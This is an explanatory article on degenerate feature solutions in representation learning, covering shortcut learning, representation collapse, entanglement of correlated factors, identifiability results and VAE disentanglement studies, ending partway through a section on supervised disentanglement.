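# Degenerate Feature Solutions in Representation Learning: Why Models Merge, Drop or Mix the Factors Behind Their Data

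## What is a degenerate feature solution?

A degenerate feature solution is a setting of a machine-learning model's parameters that reaches, or nearly reaches, the lowest possible training loss even though the model's features do not correspond to the separate causes of its data. For example, a classifier whose training pictures show cows only on grass may learn a single feature for cow-on-grass, or a feature for grass and none for cows. In both cases it classifies every training picture correctly, so training has no errors left to correct. But the model may misclassify a cow on a beach, and an engineer who inspects it may mistake its grass feature for a cow feature.

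Researchers in representation learning, the study of how models turn raw data into useful internal descriptions, use different terms for degenerate feature solutions. Those who train models without labels speak of collapse, those who study classifiers speak of shortcuts, and those who look for the separate causes behind the data speak of entanglement. Even "degenerate solution" has no fixed meaning. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), which describes a model that predicts the representation of one part of its data from another, applies the phrase to three failures of that model. Only one concerns features, and it occurs when the encoder maps many distinct inputs to nearly the same state. The other two concern how the model represents uncertainty in its predictions.

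### Encoders, factors and features

A model receives an image as a long list of pixel values, x. Its encoder converts that list into a vector of numbers, z, called the representation. In the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), the aim is a representation that is both compact and structured. A degenerate solution can be very compact, but it lacks the structure.

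Structure here means a match with the factors behind the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes the usual picture, in which a few factors, such as which object is present and where it stands, first take on values, and those values then produce the observation. Which factors are relevant depends partly on the task. For pictures of fruit, *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) lists type, colour and size as relevant and treats background colour and shadows as nuisances. A nuisance can still affect a model, so for pictures of cows and grass it is safer to treat the background as a factor too.

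A feature is a property of the input that the model computes, so it belongs to the model rather than to the world. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) sets out the common working definition, in which each feature has its own direction in a layer's activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. Definitions differ on whether a feature must correspond to a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal computations of trained networks, requires a feature's activation to predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature only as a subspace of the representation and treats whether it means anything as an empirical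 question. This looser definition suits degenerate solutions better because it allows a feature to correspond to no single factor.

A representation is disentangled when each of its coordinates depends on one factor. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a match with the true factors up to reordering, rescaling and shifting. For example, if the animal is encoded in the third coordinate instead of the first, with its value doubled, the representation is still disentangled. Factors are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to such changes. When factors are not identifiable, a disentangled model and a degenerate one can fit the same data equally well.

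### A loss with many minima

The training loss is the average penalty for the model's errors on the training examples, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Engineers then usually check the model on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used in training.

More than one model may reach the lowest loss. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The equation x + y = 10, for instance, has infinitely many solutions. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data, and point out that the choice among them is then arbitrary.

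*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines this set of predictors exactly. For a small tolerance ε, the ε-optimal set contains every available predictor whose expected loss is at most ε. Its members make nearly identical predictions on data from the training distribution, so a held-out test from the same distribution cannot distinguish them. The choice among them is arbitrary only in the sense that the loss does not determine it. The network's design and the training method may still strongly favour some members.

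### Two animals and two backgrounds

The smallest useful case has two factors with two values each. Let a be the animal (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel) and b the background (1 for grass, 0 for sand). The label is the animal, so y = a. As in the running example of Lee and colleagues, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. The support of the data therefore contains only two of the four possible combinations of (a, b), which are (0,0) and (1,1).

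A rule for the label assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the four cells, so there are sixteen possible rules. The training data fix the entries in two cells and leave the other two free, so four rules fit the data perfectly.

| Picture | (a, b) | In training? | Correct label | "a" | "b" | "a and b" | "a or b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand | (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on grass | (1,1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
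| Cow on sand | (1,0) | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Camel on grass | (0,1) | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four rules have zero training error. Of the two unseen cells, "a" gets both right, "b" gets both wrong, and "a and b" and "a or b" each get one right. A million more pictures of cows on grass would not change this, because they fall in a cell where the rules agree.

Lee and colleagues observe that one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between an animal classifier ("a") and a background classifier ("b"). Choosing among all four rules also requires a labelled picture of a camel on grass, because the cow on sand rules out "b" and "a and b" but not "a or b".

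Real data rarely follow such a strict pattern. If one picture in a hundred breaks it, the rule "b" is wrong on one per cent of the training set, so "a" has a slightly lower loss. This is why the definition includes "very nearly". *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that no model can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of examples in which the concepts differ can be enough. In practice, a model may not learn the difference from so few examples.

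Rival rules can also come from factors the designer did not have in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy task of telling stars from moons. A model can solve it on the training pictures by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location (the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner).

### The kinds of degenerate solution

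The table lists outputs. Degenerate features sit one level deeper, in the representation, and quite different representations can lie behind the same output. With two coordinates, z = (z₁, z₂), the main kinds look like this:

- Constant output: every picture receives the same vector, which therefore holds no information about the input.
- Lost dimensions: the vectors vary, but only within a smaller space than the representation offers, for example along one line in the plane.
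- One merged feature: a single coordinate stands for two factors jointly, as "a and b" does for cow-on-grass.
- The easier feature alone: the encoder computes the background, supposing that to be simpler to detect, and omits the animal.
- Redundant copies: several coordinates carry the same factor, as in z = (b, b).
- Mixing without loss of information: each coordinate depends on both factors, as in z = (a + b, a − b), yet half the sum of the coordinates gives back a and half their difference gives back b.

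The loss determines which of these solutions are possible. A classifier's loss rules out a constant output, which cannot separate cows from camels. But a constant output is a perfect solution for a loss that only measures how well the model predicts one representation from another, because a predictor that always outputs the constant makes no errors, as Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) explain in *I Act Therefore I Am*. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes a partial collapse, in which only some classes share a representation. A merged feature can also damage only part of the representation. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) gives the case of three factors, two merged and one separate, and allows that such a representation may keep some of the benefits of full separation.

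Redundant copies of a feature can defeat one method of finding alternatives to a shortcut, which is to train several predictors and require them to be independent of one another. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that if the predictors share a trainable encoder, training may satisfy this requirement by spreading redundant features over several channels, without making the predictors more varied.

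Liu and colleagues draw the most important distinction, between collapse, which discards information, and mixing, which keeps all of it but distributes it badly. Measures against collapse do not prevent mixing, because many losses have the same value for mixed and separated representations. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) makes the same point about generative models, which can explain the data perfectly without uncovering any meaningful structure behind them.

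Whether a solution loses information also depends on which inputs are considered. The feature "a and b" separates the two training cells, so checking the training data alone would reveal no collapse. Across all four cells, however, the feature gives 0 to a camel on sand, a camel on grass and a cow on sand.

### Two meanings of "entangled"

People use "entangled" to describe both data and models. In data, it means that the factors are statistically dependent, so that anyone who knows the background can guess the animal. "Correlated" is a better word for this. In a model, it means that single coordinates of the representation carry combinations of factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) uses "correlation" for the data and "entanglement" for what the model learns, as does *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), a paper on image classifiers.

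Factors can be correlated without being mixed in the representation, and the reverse is also possible. If two fair coin tosses, a and b, are encoded as (a + b, a − b), the representation mixes independent factors. If the cows and camels are encoded with one coordinate for the animal and one for the background, the representation is disentangled even though the factors are perfectly correlated. Almudévar and Ortega illustrate this second case with fruit. A coordinate that encodes only shape still allows a good guess at colour, because a banana is most likely yellow, but this correlation comes from the data rather than the encoder. They therefore don't require full independence, only that a coordinate add no information about the other factors once the value of its own factor is known. In the cow-and-camel training data, the animal determines the background, so a coordinate that computes any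 of the four rules meets even this condition.

Papers use "entangled" in different senses. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) describes factors as entangled in the raw data, meaning that they interact in producing the observation, so that no simple projection separates them. For example, a pixel's brightness depends on both the lamp and the surface, even if the two are independent of each other. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* uses a narrower sense for representations, in which mixing need not count as entanglement if an invertible map can undo it, so (a + b, a − b) is not entangled by that standard.

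### When it does harm

A degenerate solution is not always bad. As long as cows stay on grass, the rule "b" is as accurate as the rule "a", and a classifier that uses both coordinates of (a + b, a − b) can recover the animal with no loss of accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

The harm appears when the data change. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that performs well on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) formalizes this for objects and backgrounds. In its formulation, the foreground determines the label, the background determines some other attribute, and a classifier that relies on the background often fails when the label and attribute are no longer correlated.

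D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they judged cancerous. Unlike in the tie between "a" and "b", a model could lower its loss by using the ink, because the doctors may have known things that the picture does not show. But the ink would be absent when the model is used to help reach a diagnosis.

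An explanation of a model can be wrong even when the model's predictions are right. Suppose a coordinate computes the rule "b". An engineer who checks the training pictures finds it on for every cow and off for every camel, and could reasonably label it "cow". Joshi and colleagues warn that high predictive accuracy does not by itself establish a mechanism. In their example from language, some methods learn concepts from pairs of texts that differ in a few respects. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the quantities the method recovers will not reflect either one separately.

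If the classifier's answer depends only on that one coordinate, switching the coordinate by hand changes "camel" to "cow" whichever of the four rules computes it. This intervention shows that the coordinate controls the answer, but not whether it represents "cow" or "grass". To find that out, the engineer has to show the model a cow on sand. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request may be only one of several representations of refusal in the model.

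## Why can a training loss not tell separated factors from mixed ones?

A model that learns without labels can mix factors even in the most favourable case, where the factors are statistically independent and every combination of them occurs in the data. Correlation makes the factors even harder to separate, as in the pictures of cows and camels, where the animal and the background always changed together.

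### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Suppose that every picture shows a disc, and that two factors determine what it looks like: its size, s₁, and its brightness, s₂. The two are independent, and each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A function f turns each pair of values into a picture, x = f(s₁, s₂). Now rotate the pair through an angle θ:

u₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ

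u₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

At 45 degrees, u₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, so each new coordinate depends equally on size and brightness. The pictures contain no trace of this change, for the following reasons:

1. The joint density of s₁ and s₂ is (1/2π) · exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on a point's distance from the origin.
2. A rotation changes neither distances nor areas. Therefore u₁² + u₂² = s₁² + s₂², and the density of (u₁, u₂) has the same formula.
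3. That formula is a bell curve in u₁ multiplied by a bell curve in u₂, so the new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians.
4. Let f′ be the function that rotates (u₁, u₂) back and then applies f. A model that draws u₁ and u₂ from standard Gaussians and applies f′ produces every picture exactly as often as a model that draws s₁ and s₂ and applies f.

A loss that measures only how well a model reproduces the distribution of the pictures therefore has the same value at every angle, however many pictures there are. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes this as an old problem in factor analysis, the statistical method that explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones.

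### Other distributions, and nonlinear mixing

The argument relies on the Gaussian's round shape. If size and brightness are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the data fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. When u₁ is at its maximum, u₂ can only be 0, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. A method that searches for independent coordinates can therefore reject the rotation.

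This is the idea behind independent component analysis (ICA). *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) recounts Comon's 1994 proof that ICA recovers independent factors from linear mixtures, up to reordering and rescaling, if at most one factor is Gaussian. The proof uses a fact that *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains: two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

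Pixels, however, are not weighted sums of size and brightness. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, independence no longer determines the factors. Darmois gave the construction that shows this in 1952. It works for any two continuous observed variables, such as the age and height of schoolchildren:

- The first new coordinate is the child's percentile for age, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁).
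- The second is the child's percentile for height among children of the same age, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

At every age, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a child's age gives no information about y₂ and the two coordinates are independent. Together they still determine age and height exactly. With more variables, each new coordinate is a percentile among cases that agree on all the earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, the procedure in linear algebra that makes vectors perpendicular one at a time.

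The construction is one of many that give independent coordinates. Starting with height instead of age, for example, gives a different pair, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out. The construction also gives independent coordinates when the true factors were dependent, so finding independent coordinates is no evidence that a method has found the factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) draws the absurd consequence that, if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable, such as a single pixel in an image, could count as one of the independent components.

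Knowing the shape of each factor's distribution doesn't help either. A percentile can be converted into a value from any distribution, so the new coordinates can match the distributions of the true factors exactly without recovering the factors themselves. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. Their 1999 journal article is the usual reference.

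### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues brought these results to the study of disentanglement. The theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* concerns any two or more independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) whose density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the support of z onto itself, with two properties:

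- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j, except on a set of probability zero. In other words, a change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z).

The proof first replaces each factor by its percentile, and each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. This makes the factors independent standard Gaussians. It then multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, which mixes all the coordinates but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Finally, it undoes the two replacements. Both replacements act on each coordinate separately, so all the mixing comes from the matrix. There are infinitely many suitable matrices.

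For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a 45-degree rotation, f leaves the point (0.50, 0.50) where it is. Raising only the first factor, to 0.84, gives Gaussian values of about (0.99, 0), which rotate to (0.70, 0.70) and convert back to (0.76, 0.76), so changing one factor moves both coordinates. Linear ICA could rule out a plain rotation of these factors, because the rotation would turn their square into a diamond, but f maps the square onto itself.

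Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. A second model of the data, with factors f(z), generates the same distribution of observations, but the same representation is completely mixed with respect to those factors. A method that uses only the observations cannot determine which factors are the real ones, so it must fail on at least one of the two models.

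The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To exploit it, the method needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, and the data must suit that bias. The theorem also assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### The variational autoencoder and its relatives

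All the methods that Locatello and colleagues tested are built on the variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input x from its representation z. In a VAE, the encoder produces a small cloud of possible vectors instead of a single one. For each coordinate j it computes a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the decoder receives zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard Gaussian noise. With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, the loss for one input is

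E‖Dec(z) − x‖² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

The parts work as follows:

- E‖Dec(z) − x‖² is the reconstruction error, averaged over the noise. It favours informative means and little noise.
- μⱼ² keeps the means close to zero, so the encoder cannot escape the noise simply by spreading the inputs far apart.
- σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1 is zero when σⱼ = 1 and grows without limit as σⱼ approaches zero. It acts as a price on precision. A coordinate with μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1 for every input costs nothing and carries no information.
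- β sets the weight of the whole second part, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's cloud and a standard Gaussian, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and minimizing the loss maximizes a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data. The β-VAE uses a larger β to make information more expensive.

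Averaged over the data, the KL part is the sum of two quantities. One is the mutual information between x and z, which measures how much the representation reveals about the input. The other measures how far the overall distribution of z is from the standard Gaussian. The relatives of the β-VAE put pressure on different parts of this sum:

| Method | Change to the VAE loss |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the whole KL part by β |
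| AnnealedVAE | Holds the KL part near a target that rises during training, so that the encoder can take up factors one at a time |
| FactorVAE, β-TCVAE | Penalize total correlation, a measure of the dependence among the coordinates of z |
| DIP-VAE-I, DIP-VAE-II | Push the coordinates towards zero correlation and fixed variance |

Penalizing dependence between coordinates does not remove the rotation problem. If the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, they remain so after any rotation, and the penalty is zero both before and after.

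### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested these six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. For each method and dataset, they used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, which produced 12,600 models in total. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's initial weights. All the models had the same network design and ten coordinates. They then scored each model on six measures of disentanglement.

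On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance and acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other values.

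Training many models with different seeds and keeping the best one requires a way to rank them, and the disentanglement scores can't be computed without the true factors, which are unknown in the intended uses of these methods. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the total loss can be computed without the factors, but they showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen on one data set did little better than chance on another. They matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7 per cent of trials when the data set and the measure stayed the same, in 59.3 per cent when only the data set changed, and in 54.9 per cent when both changed.

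The penalties did not even reliably make the dimensions of the final representation independent. For most methods, a stronger penalty reduced the dependence among the noisy samples of z but increased it among the means, which people normally use as the representation. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, including photographs of a robotic arm, and still found no way to identify the good runs without labels.

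### Why VAEs often separate factors anyway

With some seeds training does succeed, and β-VAEs line up their coordinates with the true factors far more often than they would by chance. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to the shape of the encoder's noise. They first prove that rotating the representation does not change the VAE's loss if the noise cloud can have any orientation. In practice, engineers give each coordinate independent noise, probably because it makes the computation easier. The cloud is then an ellipse whose axes run parallel to the coordinate axes. Rotating the representation would tilt the ellipse, and the encoder cannot produce a tilted one, so some orientations have a lower loss than others.

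Their worked example uses a decoder that turns (z₁, z₂) into three numbers, 4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂ and 5z₁ − z₂. Noise in the two coordinates adds an expected error of 50σ₁² + 3σ₂², where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². When the noise is small, the KL part mostly depends on the product σ₁σ₂, so for a given KL value, less noise in one coordinate means more in the other. If the product is K, the error is smallest when z₁ has much less noise than z₂, and that minimum is 2√(50 · 3) · K, or about 24.5K.

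Rotating the representation by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to undo the rotation leaves the reconstructions unchanged when there is no noise. But the two coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and with noise the smallest possible error is about 52.4K, more than twice that of the original orientation. The original orientation has a lower error because one coordinate matters a great deal and the other very little, so the encoder can represent the second less precisely.

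More generally, Rolínek and colleagues prove that this noise error is lowest when small changes in different coordinates change the decoder's output in perpendicular directions. The effect resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If each factor happens to change the data along one of these directions, the VAE separates the factors.

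To test the explanation, they let the encoder of a β-VAE produce noise clouds tilted relative to the latent axes. The average disentanglement score, for which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on dSprites, a standard set of computer-drawn shapes. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.09. On a simple artificial data set with two linearly mixed factors, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71.

The mechanism depends on the factors having unequal effects. When the two factors in the artificial data had the same scale, the β-VAE learned axes at a different angle on each run and scored 0.51 on average. Stretching one factor by 20 per cent raised the score to 0.76, and stretching it by 50 per cent raised it to 0.98. The factors were equally independent in all three cases. Only their relative variance changed, which has nothing to do with whether they are separate causes.

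Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, then asked whether the standard benchmarks happen to suit this bias. They trained several β-VAEs on each data set and selected the most disentangled and the most mixed. Next they trained another network to alter every image slightly, without changing the factors, to make the mixed representation easier to decode and the disentangled one harder.

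On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the β-VAE's average mutual information gap fell from 0.60 to 0.09. This score is high when one coordinate carries much more information about a factor than any other coordinate does. With random noise of the same size, the score was 0.66, so the drop came from the pattern of the changes rather than their size. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE also lost more than half their scores. A non-VAE method that uses the time order of observations was unaffected, scoring 0.44 before and 0.47 after. The results on dSprites are less clear, because random noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score there from 0.23 to 0.14.

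These alterations were designed to cause failure, so they don't show how often VAEs fail on natural images. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient structure of the benchmarks. Their work and the earlier paper explain why VAEs can succeed despite the theorem, because the loss that engineers use changes when the representation is rotated. Training favours the orientation in which noise adds least to the loss. That orientation matches the factors only by luck, and an engineer who doesn't know the factors can't check whether it does.

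### The same freedom in predictive models

Unlike a VAE, which has to rebuild its input, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) only has to predict one representation from another. Its encoder f turns a context and a target, such as two parts of an image, into vectors, and its predictor p is trained to compute the target's vector from the context's. The loss is the squared distance ‖p(f(x_context)) − f(x_target)‖².

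Suppose we replace the encoder f with f_A(x) = A f(x), where A is any invertible matrix. For example, A might turn the coordinates (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). We also replace the predictor p with p_A(z) = A p(A⁻¹z), which unmixes the context's vector, predicts as before and mixes the result again. Every prediction error e then becomes Ae. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social-JEPA* that errors of zero stay zero for any A. If the errors are not zero, the loss still stays the same when A is a rotation, because a rotation doesn't change the length of e.

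Other matrices do change a non-zero loss, but the change doesn't favour separated factors. For example, multiplying the whole representation by 0.1 divides the squared error by 100, which pushes the encoder towards collapse unless something else in the training prevents it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained separate JEPAs on different views of the same scenes and found that a single matrix could approximately translate one model's representation into the other's. The models had evidently learned much the same information, but this does not show that either separated the factors, because a matrix can relate mixed representations as well as separated ones.

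### Grades of identifiability

Researchers say that a model is identifiable up to some kind of change when any two versions of it that give the data the same distribution differ only by that kind of change. Komanduri and colleagues write this as p_θ(x) = p_θ̂(x) ⟹ θ ~ θ̂, where θ and θ̂ are the two settings of the parameters and "~" means "equivalent up to the permitted change". The value of the guarantee depends on what is permitted. With three true factors s₁, s₂ and s₃, the main grades are:

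| Grade | Permitted change | Example of a learned representation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinatewise | Reordering, and a separate invertible function for each factor | (s₂³, 5s₁, −s₃) |
| Blockwise | Reordering of groups of factors, and any invertible mixing within a group | (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂, s₃) |
| Linear | Any invertible matrix, and a shift | (s₁ + s₂, s₂ + s₃, s₁ + s₃) |

Only the coordinatewise grade guarantees disentanglement. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes the freedom this grade still leaves as trivial compared with the non-uniqueness of nonlinear ICA. Some stricter definitions allow only rescaling and shifting of each factor, which would exclude the cube in the first example.

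Blockwise identifiability is useful when the groups are meaningful. If s₁ and s₂ are an object's horizontal and vertical position and s₃ is its colour, the second example still separates position from colour. Linear identifiability guarantees that a weighted sum of the coordinates recovers each factor, but finding the weights usually requires labels. Komanduri and colleagues stress that this guarantee does not imply disentanglement, because each learned coordinate may still combine several factors.

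Linear ICA reaches the coordinatewise grade with non-Gaussian factors, but only the linear grade with Gaussian ones. Predictive models also reach at most the linear grade if the loss does not constrain the matrix A. A nonlinear model that assumes only independence reaches none of the three grades, because age percentiles and height-for-age percentiles need not be linear functions of any true factor. To reach the coordinatewise grade, it needs further assumptions or information, such as a class label or time stamp for every observation.

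## What goes wrong when the factors are correlated in the data?

If the factors are independent, a loss that rewards independent coordinates gives separated and mixed factors the same score. But if the factors are correlated, coordinates that match them are also correlated, so the loss penalizes the correct separation and favours a mixture.

### Why the loss now favours a mixture

Consider body height, s₁, and foot length, s₂, the running example of Träuble, Creager and colleagues in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*. Suppose that the two are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, and that we scale each to mean 0 and variance 1. A representation with one coordinate per factor then has a correlation of 0.8 between its coordinates. Compare it with the normalized sum and difference:

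u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

- The variance of u₁ is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8.
- The variance of u₂ is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2.
- The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence.

The first coordinate measures a person's overall size, and the second measures how small the feet are for the height. Dividing them by √1.8 and √0.2 gives two independent standard Gaussians, the distribution that the VAE loss rewards. A penalty on dependence is therefore zero for these mixed coordinates and positive for the true factors. Other independent pairs exist, but height and foot length are not one of them.

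The likelihood of the data also favours the mixture. A generative model that uses one coordinate for height and another for foot length, and draws them independently, produces too many tall people with small feet. In the Gaussian example, the best such model has an average log-likelihood about 0.51 below that of the true distribution (−½ ln(1 − 0.8²)), so it gives a typical person only 60 per cent of the correct probability density. A model that uses the sum and difference can match the true distribution exactly.

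Träuble and colleagues prove this more generally. They assume that the model's coordinates have a fixed, independent distribution, that the true factors are dependent, and that a smooth invertible map turns one distribution into the other. The model can then reach the best possible likelihood only if its representation is mixed. A disentangled model computes each factor from a different coordinate, so independent coordinates produce independent factors, whose distribution cannot equal the true one. Under the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, a disentangled model is one of many equally good solutions, but here it is strictly worse than a mixed one.

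VAEs maximize only a lower bound on the likelihood and have biases of their own, so the proof does not establish what they learn in practice. However, one of those biases is the preference for principal directions that Rolínek and colleagues described. The sum has nine times the variance of the difference, so this preference also favours u₁ and u₂ if height and foot length affect the pixels about equally.

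### What 4,260 models learned

Träuble and colleagues tested this on image data sets by sampling the training pictures so that two chosen factors, c₁ and c₂, were correlated:

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²)

Here α rescales c₂ to the range of c₁, and σ is the width of the band around the line c₁ = αc₂, as a fraction of the range. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The other factors varied independently.

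They trained 2,880 models without labels, using the six VAE methods from the study by Locatello and colleagues, with six settings and five seeds for each method. The other 1,380 models received some extra information. To measure mixing, they trained a predictor of each factor on the coordinates and recorded how heavily it relied on each one. The score for a pair of factors is high if both predictors rely heavily on shared coordinates. The averages without labels were:

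| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robotic arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two datasets. One poor method does not explain it, since the six methods' averages on Shapes3D at σ = 0.2 ranged from 0.28 to 0.48. At the same correlation strength, two other Shapes3D factor pairs scored 0.29 (object colour and size) and 0.25 (object colour and angle).

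The models also mixed the factors, as the Gaussian example predicts. In the Shapes3D model with the best disentanglement score at σ = 0.2, one coordinate changed size and angle together along the line of correlation, and another changed them across it. The factors had not collapsed, because the model still kept the information about both. It could reconstruct objects whose combination of size and angle had practically zero probability in training, and it placed them where an extension of its grid of known combinations would put them.

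Mixing correlated factors can still make predictions unfair. If one of the factors is a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, a prediction of the other factor from the mixed coordinates may depend on that attribute. The researchers' measure of this unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation.

### Repair with a few labels

Because the information is still there, a small correction after training can separate the factors. Träuble and colleagues found the two mixed coordinates, fitted a linear regression from them to the two true factors, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled pictures, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score at σ = 0.2 was only a little lower, at 0.15.

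The linear correction fails when the mixture involves more than two coordinates, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network can replace the regression in such cases. With 1,000 labels, it reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and angle. The researchers drew the labelled pictures for this test from data without the correlation, so the method needs some examples of the rare combinations.

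Training on pairs of pictures that differ in a single factor helped even more, although no label identified that factor. The resulting models often reached a perfect disentanglement score, even when the pairs also followed the correlation.

### Full supervision does not rescue independence

Labels for every factor do not solve the problem if the loss still rewards independence. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, show this with two Gaussian factors that again have a correlation of 0.8. The model receives a noisy measurement of each, x₁ = s₁ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂, and learns one coordinate per factor from labelled examples. They compared three objectives:

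| Objective | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 (training) | Variance explained at correlation 0 (test) | How the model estimates s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ |
| Labels, independent coordinates | 69.8% | 65.0% | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ |
| Labels, conditionally independent coordinates | 90.9% | 90.9% | From x₁ alone |

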